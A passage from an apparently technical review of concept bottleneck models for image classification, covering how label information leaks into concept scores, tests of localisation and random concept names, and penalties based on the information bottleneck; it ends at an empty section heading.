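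The choice of labels can also determine whether a model appears to leak. Suppose two species are equally common, and only the first has a yellow belly. Half the photographs of each species hide the belly, and the per-image labels record "yellow belly" only when it is visible. A model recognises the species by the head and reports a yellow belly for every bird of the first species. Its prediction and the class-level label each carry 1 bit about the species, so there is no leakage relative to the class-level label. The per-image label carries only 0.31 bits, so the same prediction leaks 0.69 bits relative to that label.

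### Three gaps between the model and its concepts

To find out whether a model's answers depend on its concept scores, Saralajew and colleagues froze the model and trained probes on its outputs. Each probe was a linear classifier that predicted the species. They then compared the probes with the model's own accuracy:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{bypass gap} &= \text{Acc}_{\text{model}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{scores}},\\
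\text{encoding gap} &= \text{Acc}_{\text{scores}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{rounded scores}},\\
\text{embedding gap} &= \text{Acc}_{\text{vectors}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{scores}}.
\end{aligned}$$

A bypass gap suggests that the model uses information missing from its displayed concept scores. The encoding gap is the accuracy lost by rounding the scores to yes or no. The embedding gap applies only to concept embedding models (CEMs) and measures how much more their internal vectors reveal about the species than the scores do.

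The table gives averages over three training runs for a jointly trained bottleneck model and a CEM. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Model and labels | Model's accuracy | Bypass gap | Encoding gap | Embedding gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck model, class-level | 72.6% | 3.6 | 0.6 | – |
| CEM, class-level | 76.9% | 7.2 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| Bottleneck model, per-image | 58.2% | 1.0 | 5.1 | – |
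| CEM, per-image | 67.5% | 15.3 | 13.5 | 16.3 |

The CEM's bypass gap is clearest with per-image labels. A probe on its scores reached 52.2% accuracy, while a probe on its vectors reached 68.6%, about the same as the model itself. The vectors therefore contained the information missing from the scores.

The 7.2 points with class-level labels are less certain. The label predictor in an ordinary bottleneck model receives only the concept values, yet that model still has a gap of 3.6 points. That gap must come from differences between the probe and the model's own label predictor, which trained together with the concepts. Part of the CEM's gap could have the same cause. A linear probe may also miss information that lies in combinations of scores.

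With class-level labels, rounding the concept values to 0 or 1 hardly reduces the probes' accuracy. Binary concepts therefore wouldn't remove the species information here. This is expected, because 112 yes-or-no values are more than enough to encode the species.

A small bypass gap doesn't show that the accuracy comes from the named concepts. With per-image labels, the bottleneck model's gap is only 1 point, but its accuracy is about 21 points higher than the workers' marks supported. The extra information must be in the concept scores themselves.

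### How species information enters the scores

Saralajew and colleagues next built a series of models that differed in a few design choices. Each model computes a vector for every concept at every location in the photograph. It compares these vectors with a learned vector for the concept, p, and uses the best match as the concept's score:

$$s_i(x) = \max_{u,v}\, \cos\big(z_i(u,v),\, p_i\big),$$

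where zᵢ(u,v) is the vector for concept i at location (u,v). A linear probe then predicts the species from the frozen scores. The probe receives nothing else, so its accuracy measures how much species information the scores contain.

The models differ mainly in how much of the image affects each vector. In ResNet50, an ordinary network, each vector depends on most or all of the photograph, while in the BagNet networks it depends on a small square of fixed size within an image 224 pixels wide. All the models in the table learned from class-level labels.

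| Area behind each score | Vectors | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | Separate for each concept | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Separate | Concepts and species | 70.6% | 55.0% |
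| Most or all of the image | Shared | Concepts only | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Shared | Concepts only | 77.2% | 20.6% |

The model in the first row reached 72.1% although its concept predictor never trained on species labels. This was possible because class-level concept labels encode the species. For the same reason, training the concept predictor separately, which normally limits leakage, limits it less on CUB.

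Limiting each score to a 33-pixel square cut the recoverable accuracy from 72% to 43%. That is a drop of about two fifths, although Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ordinary network's scores came from beyond a local patch. Not all of the drop came from removing leakage. Concept accuracy also fell, because a small square can't show the shape of a wing or a pattern that spans several parts of the bird.

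As noted earlier, adding the species loss made the scores better signs of the species and worse signs of the concepts.

Sharing one vector among all the concepts lowered both accuracies. A single vector can't closely match the learned vectors for both a wing's colour and its pattern unless those two vectors are nearly the same, so when concepts are found in the same place, a closer match to one can mean a worse match to another.

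Another possible route is the length of the vectors. An ordinary bottleneck model computes a score as

$$w_i \cdot h = \lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_i,$$

where all the concepts share the image vector h. A longer h pushes many scores towards their extremes at once. In a separate experiment, removing the effect of both lengths cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, while concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%. Saralajew and colleagues infer that length carries species information. But the scores in the table ignore length too, and they still supported 72.1% when each concept had its own vector, so length isn't essential.

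With 33-pixel squares, separate vectors and no species loss, the probe reached 42.8% with class-level labels and 25.2% with per-image labels. Saralajew and colleagues consider this close to the 37.5% from the workers' marks. However, similar accuracy doesn't prove that the model used the same evidence as the workers.

They describe the series as evidence about mechanisms, not an exact causal breakdown. They didn't test every combination of choices, and replacing ResNet50 with a BagNet changes more than the visible area. The models in the series also received photographs cropped around the bird, while the CEM and the jointly trained bottleneck model used a different network and uncropped photographs. We therefore can't subtract one row from another to find how many points of a published model's accuracy come from each source.

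### Whether the model looks at the right part

A model can predict a concept correctly from the wrong part of the bird. In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) give the example of a grey forehead, which a standard model predicted with a probability of 86.4%. When they removed the head from the picture, the probability fell only to 82.7%.

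Misplaced saliency maps suggested this problem in 2021, and Huang and colleagues later measured how common it is. For each concept, they found the point that most influenced the prediction, drew a 90-pixel square around it and checked whether the square contained the right body part. Across eight networks, the square contained the right part only 11.7% to 26.2% of the time for standard bottleneck models. Hard models did about as badly, at 10.4% to 28.1%, so making the concepts binary doesn't solve the problem.

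Their own model compares parts of the image with learned examples and scored up to 70.5%, with similar species accuracy. The comparison isn't entirely even, because they located its evidence with the model's own maps but used a separate attribution method for the others. A more direct test also favoured their model. Its concept accuracy fell sharply when they blacked out the relevant part of the image, as it should. One of the model's training losses pulls concepts about the same body part towards the same place, so training requires knowing which concepts belong together.

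*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* compares the effects of hiding relevant and irrelevant parts of an image. On CUB, hiding the relevant part changed a standard model's concept predictions by 0.113 on average, and hiding an unrelated part changed them by 0.107. For a CEM, the changes were 0.035 and 0.034. Covering a bird's tail, for example, left the predicted tail colour unchanged. On photographs of everyday objects, where the labels describe each image, the standard model did somewhat better, with changes of 0.144 and 0.095.

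But class-level labels can't be the only cause. The same paper trained networks on drawings in which the shapes were independent of one another. The deepest networks predicted every concept correctly, but carefully chosen changes outside a concept's region could still shift its prediction by more than 0.9.

Saralajew and colleagues could isolate the effect of the labels because each score in their 33-pixel model can be traced to an exact square. For each concept that the model correctly predicted as present, they checked whether the square's centre lay within about 34 pixels of the right body part.

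| Body part | Class-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |

With class-level labels, the model often used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. This works because the head is a good guide to the species, and the species determines every concept label. Per-image labels weakened this shortcut but didn't produce precise localisation. In a stricter test, the square had to be closer to the right part than to another part with the same attribute. The model trained on per-image labels passed 56.9% of the time, where chance is 50%.

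They also blurred parts of the photographs. In the 33-pixel model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the relevant part lowered the concept score by 0.437, compared with about 0.08 for a random area. In the CEM, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the drops were 0.034 for the relevant part and 0.017 for a random area. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the CEM's species prediction in 19.4% of cases. Blurring in general may have caused some of these changes, and probabilities close to 1 can hide changes in the underlying logits. Even so, the displayed concepts would have given a user little indication of why the predicted species changed.

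*SUB* (2025) tests the problem with 38,400 synthetic images, each showing a bird with one attribute replaced. A model that infers concepts from the species should fail on these images, because the altered bird no longer has all the usual attributes of its species. The bottleneck models did fail to generalise to these new combinations of familiar concepts.

### Wrong evidence and bypasses

Reading a concept from the wrong evidence is different from bypassing it. In a bypass, the label predictor uses information that is missing from the displayed concept scores. For example, a CEM may display a correct score for a yellow belly but identify the species from other information in its vectors. A probe on the scores can reveal this, because it will predict the species less accurately than the model does.

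If the model instead infers the yellow belly from the head, the label predictor may rely entirely on the displayed score. The bypass gap can then be zero, and rounding the score may change nothing. Detecting the problem requires changing the picture, for instance by hiding the belly and checking whether the score falls.

The two problems also affect corrections differently. After a bypass, correcting the belly colour may have little effect, because the answer depends on other information. When the belly score is a sign of the species, correcting it can have a large effect, but not the one the user intends. Saralajew and colleagues didn't test corrections, but *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a case with black terns. Most of the photographs show birds with black underparts, so the class-level label is "black" even for the few birds with white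 underparts. If a user truthfully tells the model that one of these few is white underneath, the model may name the wrong species.

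## Do concepts taken from vision-language models leak?

Models that take their concepts from a vision-language model can leak heavily. Their concept scores are continuous, and there are often enough of them to preserve nearly everything the underlying network has computed about the image. Some of these models stay just as accurate when researchers replace the concept names with random words. Most measures of leakage need true concept values, but people use these models mainly when nobody has collected those values.

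### How label-free models work

Vision-language models such as CLIP compare images with text by turning each into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The dot product of the two embeddings is high if the text matches the image.

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, used CLIP to build bottleneck models without human concept labels. They asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class. After they removed unsuitable names, such as near-duplicates and names too similar to a class name, 211 concepts remained for CUB and 4,505 for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. CLIP scored every training image against every name. An existing image network, the backbone, extracted features from each image, and they trained a linear layer to turn these features into one score per name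 that followed CLIP's scores. They then fitted a linear label predictor with about 30 nonzero weights per class. The resulting model named the right species for 74.3% of the bird photographs, compared with 76.7% for a standard network.

This is sequential training, which doesn't prevent leakage, as the parity experiment showed. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) nevertheless calls a sequential version of its own model a "zero-leakage protocol". For the birds, label information also enters through the backbone, which had already learned to classify the 200 species before anyone added concepts to it.

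CLIP's scores aren't probabilities either. According to *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), they run from about 10 to 30 on a scale where 100 would be a perfect match. On CIFAR10's small images, 90% of the scores lay between 11 and 19. As with logits, a user who wants to correct a concept has no obvious value to enter.

### Why the names may not matter

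Let z be the backbone's features, W_C the weights that turn them into concept scores, and W_F the weights of the label predictor. If both steps are linear, they combine into one:

$$\hat{y} = W_F (W_C z) = (W_F W_C)\, z.$$

Apart from constants, the model is a linear classifier on the features. Changing the concept names changes W_C, but the label predictor can often learn a new W_F that compensates.

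Suppose the backbone represents each animal by two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the best rule is to answer "cat" if 3z₁ − z₂ is positive. The table shows two models with different concepts.

| Concept names | First score | Second score | Label predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fur", "tail" | z₁ + z₂ | z₁ − z₂ | 1 × first + 2 × second |
| "jurisprudence", "pizza" | 2z₁ + z₂ | z₁ + z₂ | 4 × first − 5 × second |

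Both label predictors compute 3z₁ − z₂, so the two models give the same answer for every image and differ only in their explanations. Neither model could reproduce the rule with just one of these scores.

In general, the scores preserve all the features if there are at least as many independent scores as features. The ImageNet model has 4,505 scores for 2,048 features, so this can hold even if many of the scores are redundant.

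Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a version of this for a concept layer with random weights that nobody has trained. Take any linear rule w·z + b on d features, and let the label predictor approximate it from k random scores. The average squared error E(k) then satisfies

$$E(k) \le \begin{cases} \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2 & \text{if } k < d,\\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } k \ge d, \end{cases}$$

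where λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. With 512 features, 256 random scores halve the limit on the error, and 512 bring it to zero. Accuracy can recover sooner, because a label can be right even if the numbers behind it are slightly off.

The theorem assumes that the label predictor can use every score. It also assumes independent random weights, but phrases with similar meanings have similar embeddings and so add less information. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) found that with 512 concepts, phrases of one to five random English words predicted the birds' species as well as GPT-3's descriptions did. With fewer concepts, phrases such as "red wings" began to do better than random words.

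### Capping the number of concepts

If leakage grows with the number of scores, limiting that number should reduce it. Srivastava and colleagues therefore proposed the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class in the label predictor:

$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\{(W_F)_{ij} \neq 0\},$$

where M is the number of classes. They recommended comparing models at an NEC of 5, since a person can easily check five concepts. Their own model, VLG-CBM, trains its concept layer on annotations from Grounding DINO, a network that finds described objects in images. The table gives label accuracy at this limit.

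| Concept layer | CIFAR10, CLIP backbone | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CUB, CLIP backbone | CUB, backbone trained on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 67.6% | 41.5% | 25.4% | 68.9% |
| Label-free model | 84.1% | 60.3% | 31.4% | 53.5% |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6% | 73.2% | 60.4% | 75.8% |

In three of the four columns, random weights do clearly worse than named concepts, as intended. But in the last column, they beat the label-free model by 15 points. The backbone had already learned to separate the species, and the label predictor could pick the five most useful of 512 random scores for each species. A cap therefore limits leakage much less when the features already separate the classes.

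The cap does make explanations more faithful to the model's predictions. People often read only a model's top few concepts, so Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species. This changed 49% of predictions for the label-free model and 81% for LaBo, which feeds CLIP's scores directly to its label predictor. It changed only 0.12% for VLG-CBM, which they had trained with the cap.

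### One concept can be enough to leak the class

The 2024 scores for VLG-CBM are no longer evidence of low leakage. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) replaced VLG-CBM's concept names with phrases such as "bird pizza" and repeated the whole procedure, including the annotation. The resulting model was still about as accurate as an ordinary network, using only one or two concepts per prediction.

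VLG-CBM leaks because, when annotating photographs, it looks for a concept only in the classes for which the language model suggested it. If the detector searches for "bird pizza" only in photographs of cardinals, no other species can get a positive annotation, so learning the concept amounts to learning to recognise cardinals. Capping the number of concepts can't prevent this leakage when a single concept identifies the class. When De Santis and colleagues searched for every concept in every photograph instead, accuracy fell substantially with both real and random concept names.

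They also replaced NEC with the number of contributing concepts (NCC). A concept's contribution to a class is its score times its weight, and NCC is the average number of concepts needed to make up 95% of the total contribution, ignoring signs. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model, while a low NCC allows a long list of concepts if each decision uses only a few of them.

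The paper's own model, M-CBM, starts from features that the backbone has learned. The multimodal language model GPT-4.1 names these features and marks them as present or absent in about 1,000 images per concept. The table gives accuracy at an NCC of 5.

| Model | CUB | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free model | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| VLG-CBM, every concept checked in every image | 69.1% | 64.6% | too costly to run |
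| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Network without concepts | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |

On the birds, M-CBM did better with real names than with random ones when three to five concepts contributed. With about ten or more concepts, the names made little difference. Even with few concepts, models with random names did far better than guessing, so De Santis and colleagues accept that NCC doesn't eliminate leakage.

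### Adding a non-linear layer

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) call the collapse of two linear steps into one the "linearity problem". On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they found that linear models reached over 85% accuracy even when the concepts were strings such as "hboxpfschan" or terms from Roman law. They list three other pitfalls: nobody checks before training whether the concepts suit the data, bottleneck models are less accurate than ordinary classifiers on the same features, and researchers have compared few of the available image networks.

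To fix the linearity problem, they compute the concept scores with two linear layers separated by a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so W_F and W_C no longer combine into one matrix. With this change, random strings lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points, whereas they had hardly affected the linear model.

The extra layer also lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 82.3% with relevant concepts. To recover some of the loss, Tapli and colleagues trained the label predictor to imitate a classifier that works directly on the backbone's features. This raised accuracy to about 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for that classifier.

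These results show that the names matter more in the non-linear model, but it may still leak. With meaningless strings, its accuracy drops 25 points from 85.5% to about 60%, which is still far above the 1% expected from guessing. Part of that drop may come from using fewer concepts, since the comparison used 2,500 random strings and 4,751 relevant concepts. The non-linear layer also learns to reproduce the scores of a vision-language model. If it did so perfectly, the scores would be a linear function of that model's image embedding, and enough of them would preserve the embedding whatever the names were. Tapli and colleagues say that the imitation step needs further tests for leakage.

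To judge a list of concepts before training, they measure how concentrated its scores are. They convert an image's 100 highest scores to probabilities and compute the entropy, which is low if a few concepts stand out and at most 4.61 nats if all are equal. With the vision-language model SAIL, the average entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. They report a clear separation for all the vision-language models they tried, but their figures for CLIP don't support this. On the ImageNet subset, the entropy was almost the same for relevant concepts (4.479) and Roman law (4.480), and on the birds it was lower for Roman law (4.422) than for the real attributes (4.456).

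### How good the supplied concepts are

In many of these models, the scores also track their concepts poorly. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) gave several models the concept lists that human annotators had used, so that they could compare the results with true values (*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*). The datasets were photographs of celebrities labelled by gender, computer-drawn shapes labelled by whether the picture contains a red pill, and CUB.

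The quality of the machine annotations varied widely. On the shapes, CLIP's annotations had a precision of 32% and a recall of 30%, meaning that about a third of the concepts it reported were correct and it missed most of the concepts that were present. On the birds, Grounding DINO's annotations had a precision of 97% and a recall of 90%. These high scores may be partly due to VLG-CBM's annotation procedure, in which the detector looks only for concepts belonging to the bird's species. The labels also depend only on the species, so the annotations can hardly differ from them.

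To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues ranked the true concepts by how strongly they correlate with the label, weakest first. They then trained one classifier on the true values of the first ℓ concepts and another on the predicted values. The least relevant concepts should predict the label poorly, so an advantage for the predicted values suggests leakage. Their score averages this advantage over all list lengths:

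$$\mathrm{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \max\big(F_1(\hat{c}_{1:\ell}) - F_1(c_{1:\ell}),\, 0\big).$$

F₁ combines precision and recall into one measure of label accuracy, and Z scales the result so that it can't exceed 1. Each cell of the table gives the model's own F₁ for the label, followed by its LEAK score.

| Model | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck model with human labels | 0.99 / 0.18 | 0.95 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.10 |
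| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.01 |
| Label-free model | 0.96 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.06 | 0.98 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.02 |

Machine-supplied concepts don't always leak more than human ones, and no model leaks least on every dataset. The near-zero scores on the birds are weak evidence, because the true concept values there depend only on the species and so already predict it very well. The concept lists were also short, and Debole and colleagues suspect that the much longer lists in the original papers, with up to ten thousand concepts, leak more label information.

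The clearest result is that a model can predict labels well from poor concepts. The 2025 paper reports concept AUCs as low as 0.17, which would be far worse than guessing, so the figures in the follow-up, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), are easier to interpret. In the follow-up, the label-free model had a concept AUC of 0.72 on the shapes, 0.68 on the faces and 0.45 on the birds, compared with 0.99, 0.93 and 0.97 for the model with human labels.

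The follow-up also tests a remedy. Experts label 340 images, and a statistical method called a Gaussian process extends their labels to images with similar embeddings. With CLIP embeddings, this raised the concept AUC to 0.95, 0.82 and 0.92. But Debole and colleagues didn't measure leakage in the new model, and its label predictor still learns from continuous scores.

### Testing without true concept values

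OIS, CTL, ICL, LEAK and the conditional measure all compare predicted concept values with true ones, so nobody can compute them for a label-free model on unannotated data. The soft–hard accuracy gap can be computed without true values, but it requires a threshold for rounding, and CLIP's scores have no natural threshold.

The most informative substitute is to repeat the whole procedure with random concept names and the same cap on the number of concepts. Reusing the original annotations would miss faults like the one in VLG-CBM. If accuracy hardly changes, the original accuracy is not evidence that the concepts match their names. The original model may still use the concepts' meaning, because the scores for real and random names can each contain enough information about the label in different ways.

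Another test is to keep only the concepts that a user would see and check whether the answer changes. In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026), a model correctly labelled an image "frying", but using only the 25 largest concept contributions changed the label to "cooking". The paper also found that a CLIP-based bottleneck model amplified gender bias almost as much as an ordinary network (8.2% against 8.7%), although most of its concepts were not about gender. It treats this as a possible sign of leakage, but another explanation is that some of the concepts, such as kitchen objects, are correlated with gender in the photographs.

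Researchers can also introduce a leak deliberately and check whether the model uses it. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* adds irrelevant concepts whose scores are noisy functions of the original concepts' scores, then counts how many the label predictor selects.

The ordinary leakage scores require true concept values for at least a sample of images. Labelling a few hundred images may be practical, as the expert labels in the follow-up by Debole and colleagues suggest, but estimates of mutual information from so few examples would be rough. Computer-drawn images, such as the robots of Skirzyński and colleagues, don't need labelling because their true concept values are known.

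## Can a training penalty remove the extra information?

A training penalty can raise the loss when a concept value carries information beyond its concept, but whether this removes leakage depends on what the penalty measures. Penalising correlation between the values doesn't work, because uncorrelated values can still reveal each other completely. Penalising the extra information works in principle. With a broader penalty on everything a concept value reveals about the image, leakage can still lower the total training loss, and the experiments with this penalty don't show that it caused the improvements.

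### Making the values uncorrelated

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, proposed a layer that takes the place of one of a network's normalisation layers. It first whitens the layer's outputs, which means centring, rescaling and mixing them until each has variance 1 and no two are correlated:

$$\psi(Z) = W(Z - \mu \mathbf{1}^T), \qquad W^T W = \Sigma^{-1}.$$

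Each column of Z holds the outputs for one image, μ is their mean and Σ is their covariance matrix. Whitened values stay uncorrelated under any rotation, so the layer can use the rotation that gives example images of concept j the highest average score on axis j. Axes without a concept remain in the layer, and their values also reach the label predictor. According to Chen and colleagues, the layer can be added to a trained network with one extra pass through the training data, and accuracy stays about the same.

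Mahinpei and colleagues tested this layer in 2021 on images of the digits 1 to 6, where the label was whether the digit is less than 4. They aligned one axis with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and left "is a 3" out of training. In most runs only one of the two axes predicted its concept well, so they examined a run in which both did, with AUCs above 0.9. That run passed all three purity checks that Chen and colleagues had used. But a small network trained on the output of any one of the eight axes could predict any of the three concepts with over 95% accuracy. Always answering "no" would be right about 83% of the time, since each concept is true of roughly one image in six.

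One reason is that each axis in an image network is a map of values, one per location, while the purity checks reduce the map to a single number. The map can show the shape of the digit even if that number reveals only one concept. In this network, the last layer received only a pooled average of each map, so the label predictor couldn't have used everything the test network found. It would have had more access if further layers had followed the whitening.

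The other reason also applies to concepts that are single numbers. Correlation measures only straight-line relationships. If U is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and V = U², then

$$\mathbb{E}[UV] = \mathbb{E}[U^3] = 0 = \mathbb{E}[U]\,\mathbb{E}[V],$$

so the correlation is zero, although U determines V. A concept predictor could do the same by giving "fur" a value of 0.95 for animals without claws, and 0.93 or 0.97 equally often for animals with claws.

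Mahinpei and colleagues therefore recommended minimising the mutual information between concept values, at least for concepts that are independent in reality. This would rule out the code for claws if "claws" were on the concept list. It wouldn't rule out the code in the pictures with light and dark backgrounds, where the values for fur and tail were fully independent but comparing them still identified every animal. Mahinpei and colleagues also acknowledged that independent values can each mix several concepts.

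### Turning mutual information into a loss

A more direct approach is to limit how much a concept value reveals about the image. This applies the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000. Under this idea, a good representation keeps the information about the input that is useful for a task and discards the rest.

Mutual information is hard to calculate, so training uses an upper bound instead. The derivation starts from an exact expression:

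$$I(X;\hat{C}) = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat{c} \mid x)\,\|\,p(\hat{c})\big).$$

KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average extra surprise of someone who expects the distribution q when the values really follow p. It is never negative. The difficult part is p(ĉ), the distribution of the concept value over all possible images. Replacing it with any convenient distribution q can only increase the result:

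$$\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat{c} \mid x)\,\|\,q(\hat{c})\big) = I(X;\hat{C}) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat{c})\,\|\,q(\hat{c})\big) \ge I(X;\hat{C}).$$

Now let the concept predictor output a centre m(x) and add random noise with standard deviation σ. If q is a normal distribution with the same spread around a target t, the divergence becomes a squared distance, which is easy to minimise:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{(m(x) - t)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

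The noise is essential because multiplying a small gap multiplies the noise too. Without noise, the label predictor in the cat and dog classifier could use a gap of 0.02 between the values for fur and tail by multiplying it by 300. If the noise has a σ of 0.1, that gap identifies the animal only 56% of the time. Identifying it 99% of the time takes a gap of about 0.33. With a target halfway between the two values, that larger gap incurs a penalty of about 2.7 nats per picture, while the label loss can fall by only 0.69 nats.

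### Penalising only the surplus

Almudévar and colleagues argue that an ordinary concept bottleneck model has no real bottleneck. Training requires each value to predict its concept and all the values together to predict the label. These requirements put information into the values but don't limit what else they contain. A value that predicts fur perfectly may also reveal the species, the background and the camera angle.

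Binary concepts only keep this surplus from the label predictor. In their own design, the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model, Almudévar and colleagues penalise the information itself. The penalty is a KL divergence between the distribution of a concept's value for a given image and a distribution that depends only on the true concept. With normal distributions, this amounts to one target for "present" and another for "absent":

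$$I(X;\hat{C}_i \mid C_i) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\big(m_i(x) - t_i(c_i)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right].$$

With the penalty, all furry animals share a target for "fur", regardless of their species or distance from the decision boundary. Any difference between their "fur" values adds to the loss. If each value has its own independent noise, the penalty is at least as large as the information that leaks about the label, and the leak can lower the label loss by at most the amount of that information. If the penalty's weight is above 1, leakage therefore adds more to the total loss than it removes.

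The targets also help with corrections. A person who confirms that fur is present can enter the target for "present", and the label predictor has seen values near that target throughout training. With a logit, it isn't obvious what value to enter.

This penalty does not remove justified uncertainty about a concept. If the targets are 1 and 0 and the image leaves a concept in doubt, the centre with the smallest expected squared distance from the target is the concept's true probability given the image. The birds in the reeds would still get a value near 0.5 for a red breast, and that value would still identify their species if the noise were small enough.

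### Penalising everything about the image

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, which appeared in February 2026, penalises all the information that the concept values hold about the image. Its objective is to maximise

$$I(Z;\hat{C}) + I(\hat{C};Y) - \beta\, I(X;\hat{C}),$$

where Z stands for the features that the network computes before the concepts, and β is the weight of the penalty. The total that it penalises has two parts:

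$$I(X;\hat{C}_i) = I(C_i;\hat{C}_i) + I(X;\hat{C}_i \mid C_i).$$

The first part is information about the concept, which the model should keep. The second is the extra information that Almudévar and colleagues penalise. Suppose half the cats and half the dogs in a collection are hairless, so that fur is independent of species.

| What the value for "fur" reveals | All information about the image | Surplus only |
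|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Species | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Fur and species | 2 bits | 1 bit |

The broader penalty does not distinguish a value that encodes the concept from one that reveals only the species, so it relies on the concept loss to separate them. The objective also rewards information about the label, which is a harder problem. If the label is the species, moving from the first row of the table to the last adds 1 bit to I(Ĉ;Y) and β bits to the penalty. The experiments used a β of 0.5, so the gain exceeds the penalty. An information bottleneck removes only information irrelevant to the label, which by definition excludes task leakage.

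The paper trains this objective in two ways. The first, which it calls IB_B, uses a bound that replaces I(X;Ĉ) with I(Z;Ĉ), which is at least as large because the model computes the concepts from Z. But the objective already rewards I(Z;Ĉ), so the penalty only shrinks that reward to (1 − β)I(Z;Ĉ). In terms of the usual losses, the result is

$$L_B = L_Y + (1-\beta)\big(L_C - H(\hat{C})\big).$$

The researchers calculate the entropy H(Ĉ) from the amount of noise in the concept values, so this loss rewards noise, and noise does make fine codes harder to use. The entropy term also damaged training at first. Label accuracy on the birds was 60.8%, and it rose to 72.6% when the researchers stopped that term from changing the image network.

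The second version, IB_E, keeps the penalty explicit:

$$L_E = L_Y + L_C + \beta\, \hat{I}(X;\hat{C}).$$

It estimates the mutual information by comparing the probability of a concept value given its own image with the probability of that value given a random batch of images.

### Changes in accuracy

The researchers added each version to several kinds of model and tested them on CUB, AwA2 and aPY. The aPY dataset has about 15,000 photographs in 32 varied classes. Each cell of the table gives three label accuracies in per cent, without a penalty, with IB_B and with IB_E, in that order.

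| Model | CUB | AwA2 | aPY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 70.8 / 72.7 / 72.6 | 87.6 / 87.8 / 87.4 | 79.7 / 85.0 / 86.0 |
| Soft, independent | 63.9 / 64.3 / 64.6 | 85.2 / 84.7 / 85.3 | 79.2 / 84.5 / 84.8 |
| Hard, independent | 64.4 / 68.9 / 69.1 | 83.6 / 82.3 / 83.4 | – |
| ProbCBM | 71.8 / 74.1 / 73.4 | 88.0 / 88.3 / 88.3 | 86.3 / 87.3 / 86.8 |
| IntCEM | 75.9 / 77.8 / 77.3 | 88.4 / 88.4 / 88.6 | 86.9 / 86.8 / 87.7 |
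| Autoregressive | 76.1 / 77.7 / 77.4 | 88.4 / 87.6 / 87.9 | 87.3 / 87.1 / 87.9 |

Label accuracy rose for every model on the birds, changed little on the animals in AwA2, and rose by 5 to 6 points for the soft models on aPY. Concept accuracy mostly stayed within about a point of its earlier level. The paper's conclusion describes the gains in label accuracy as uniform, which doesn't fit the AwA2 results.

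It isn't clear that the penalty produced these gains. The models with a penalty also have extra layers that add noise to the concept values, and the researchers didn't test those layers with β set to 0. When they varied β from 0.1 to 0.9, the label accuracy of the soft joint model with IB_E stayed between 72.4% and 72.9% on the birds, so the noise or the extra layers may account for much of the improvement. The researchers called the comparison across β values inconclusive.

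*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* also proves that the penalty lowers a theoretical upper limit on the error for new images, but only if β is small enough. For the 4,796 training photographs of birds, β must be at most about 0.002, so the theorem doesn't cover any value the researchers tried.

Higher label accuracy wouldn't be evidence of less leakage, because leakage usually raises accuracy, and training noise can help a network generalise whether or not its concepts leak.

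### Changes in the leakage scores

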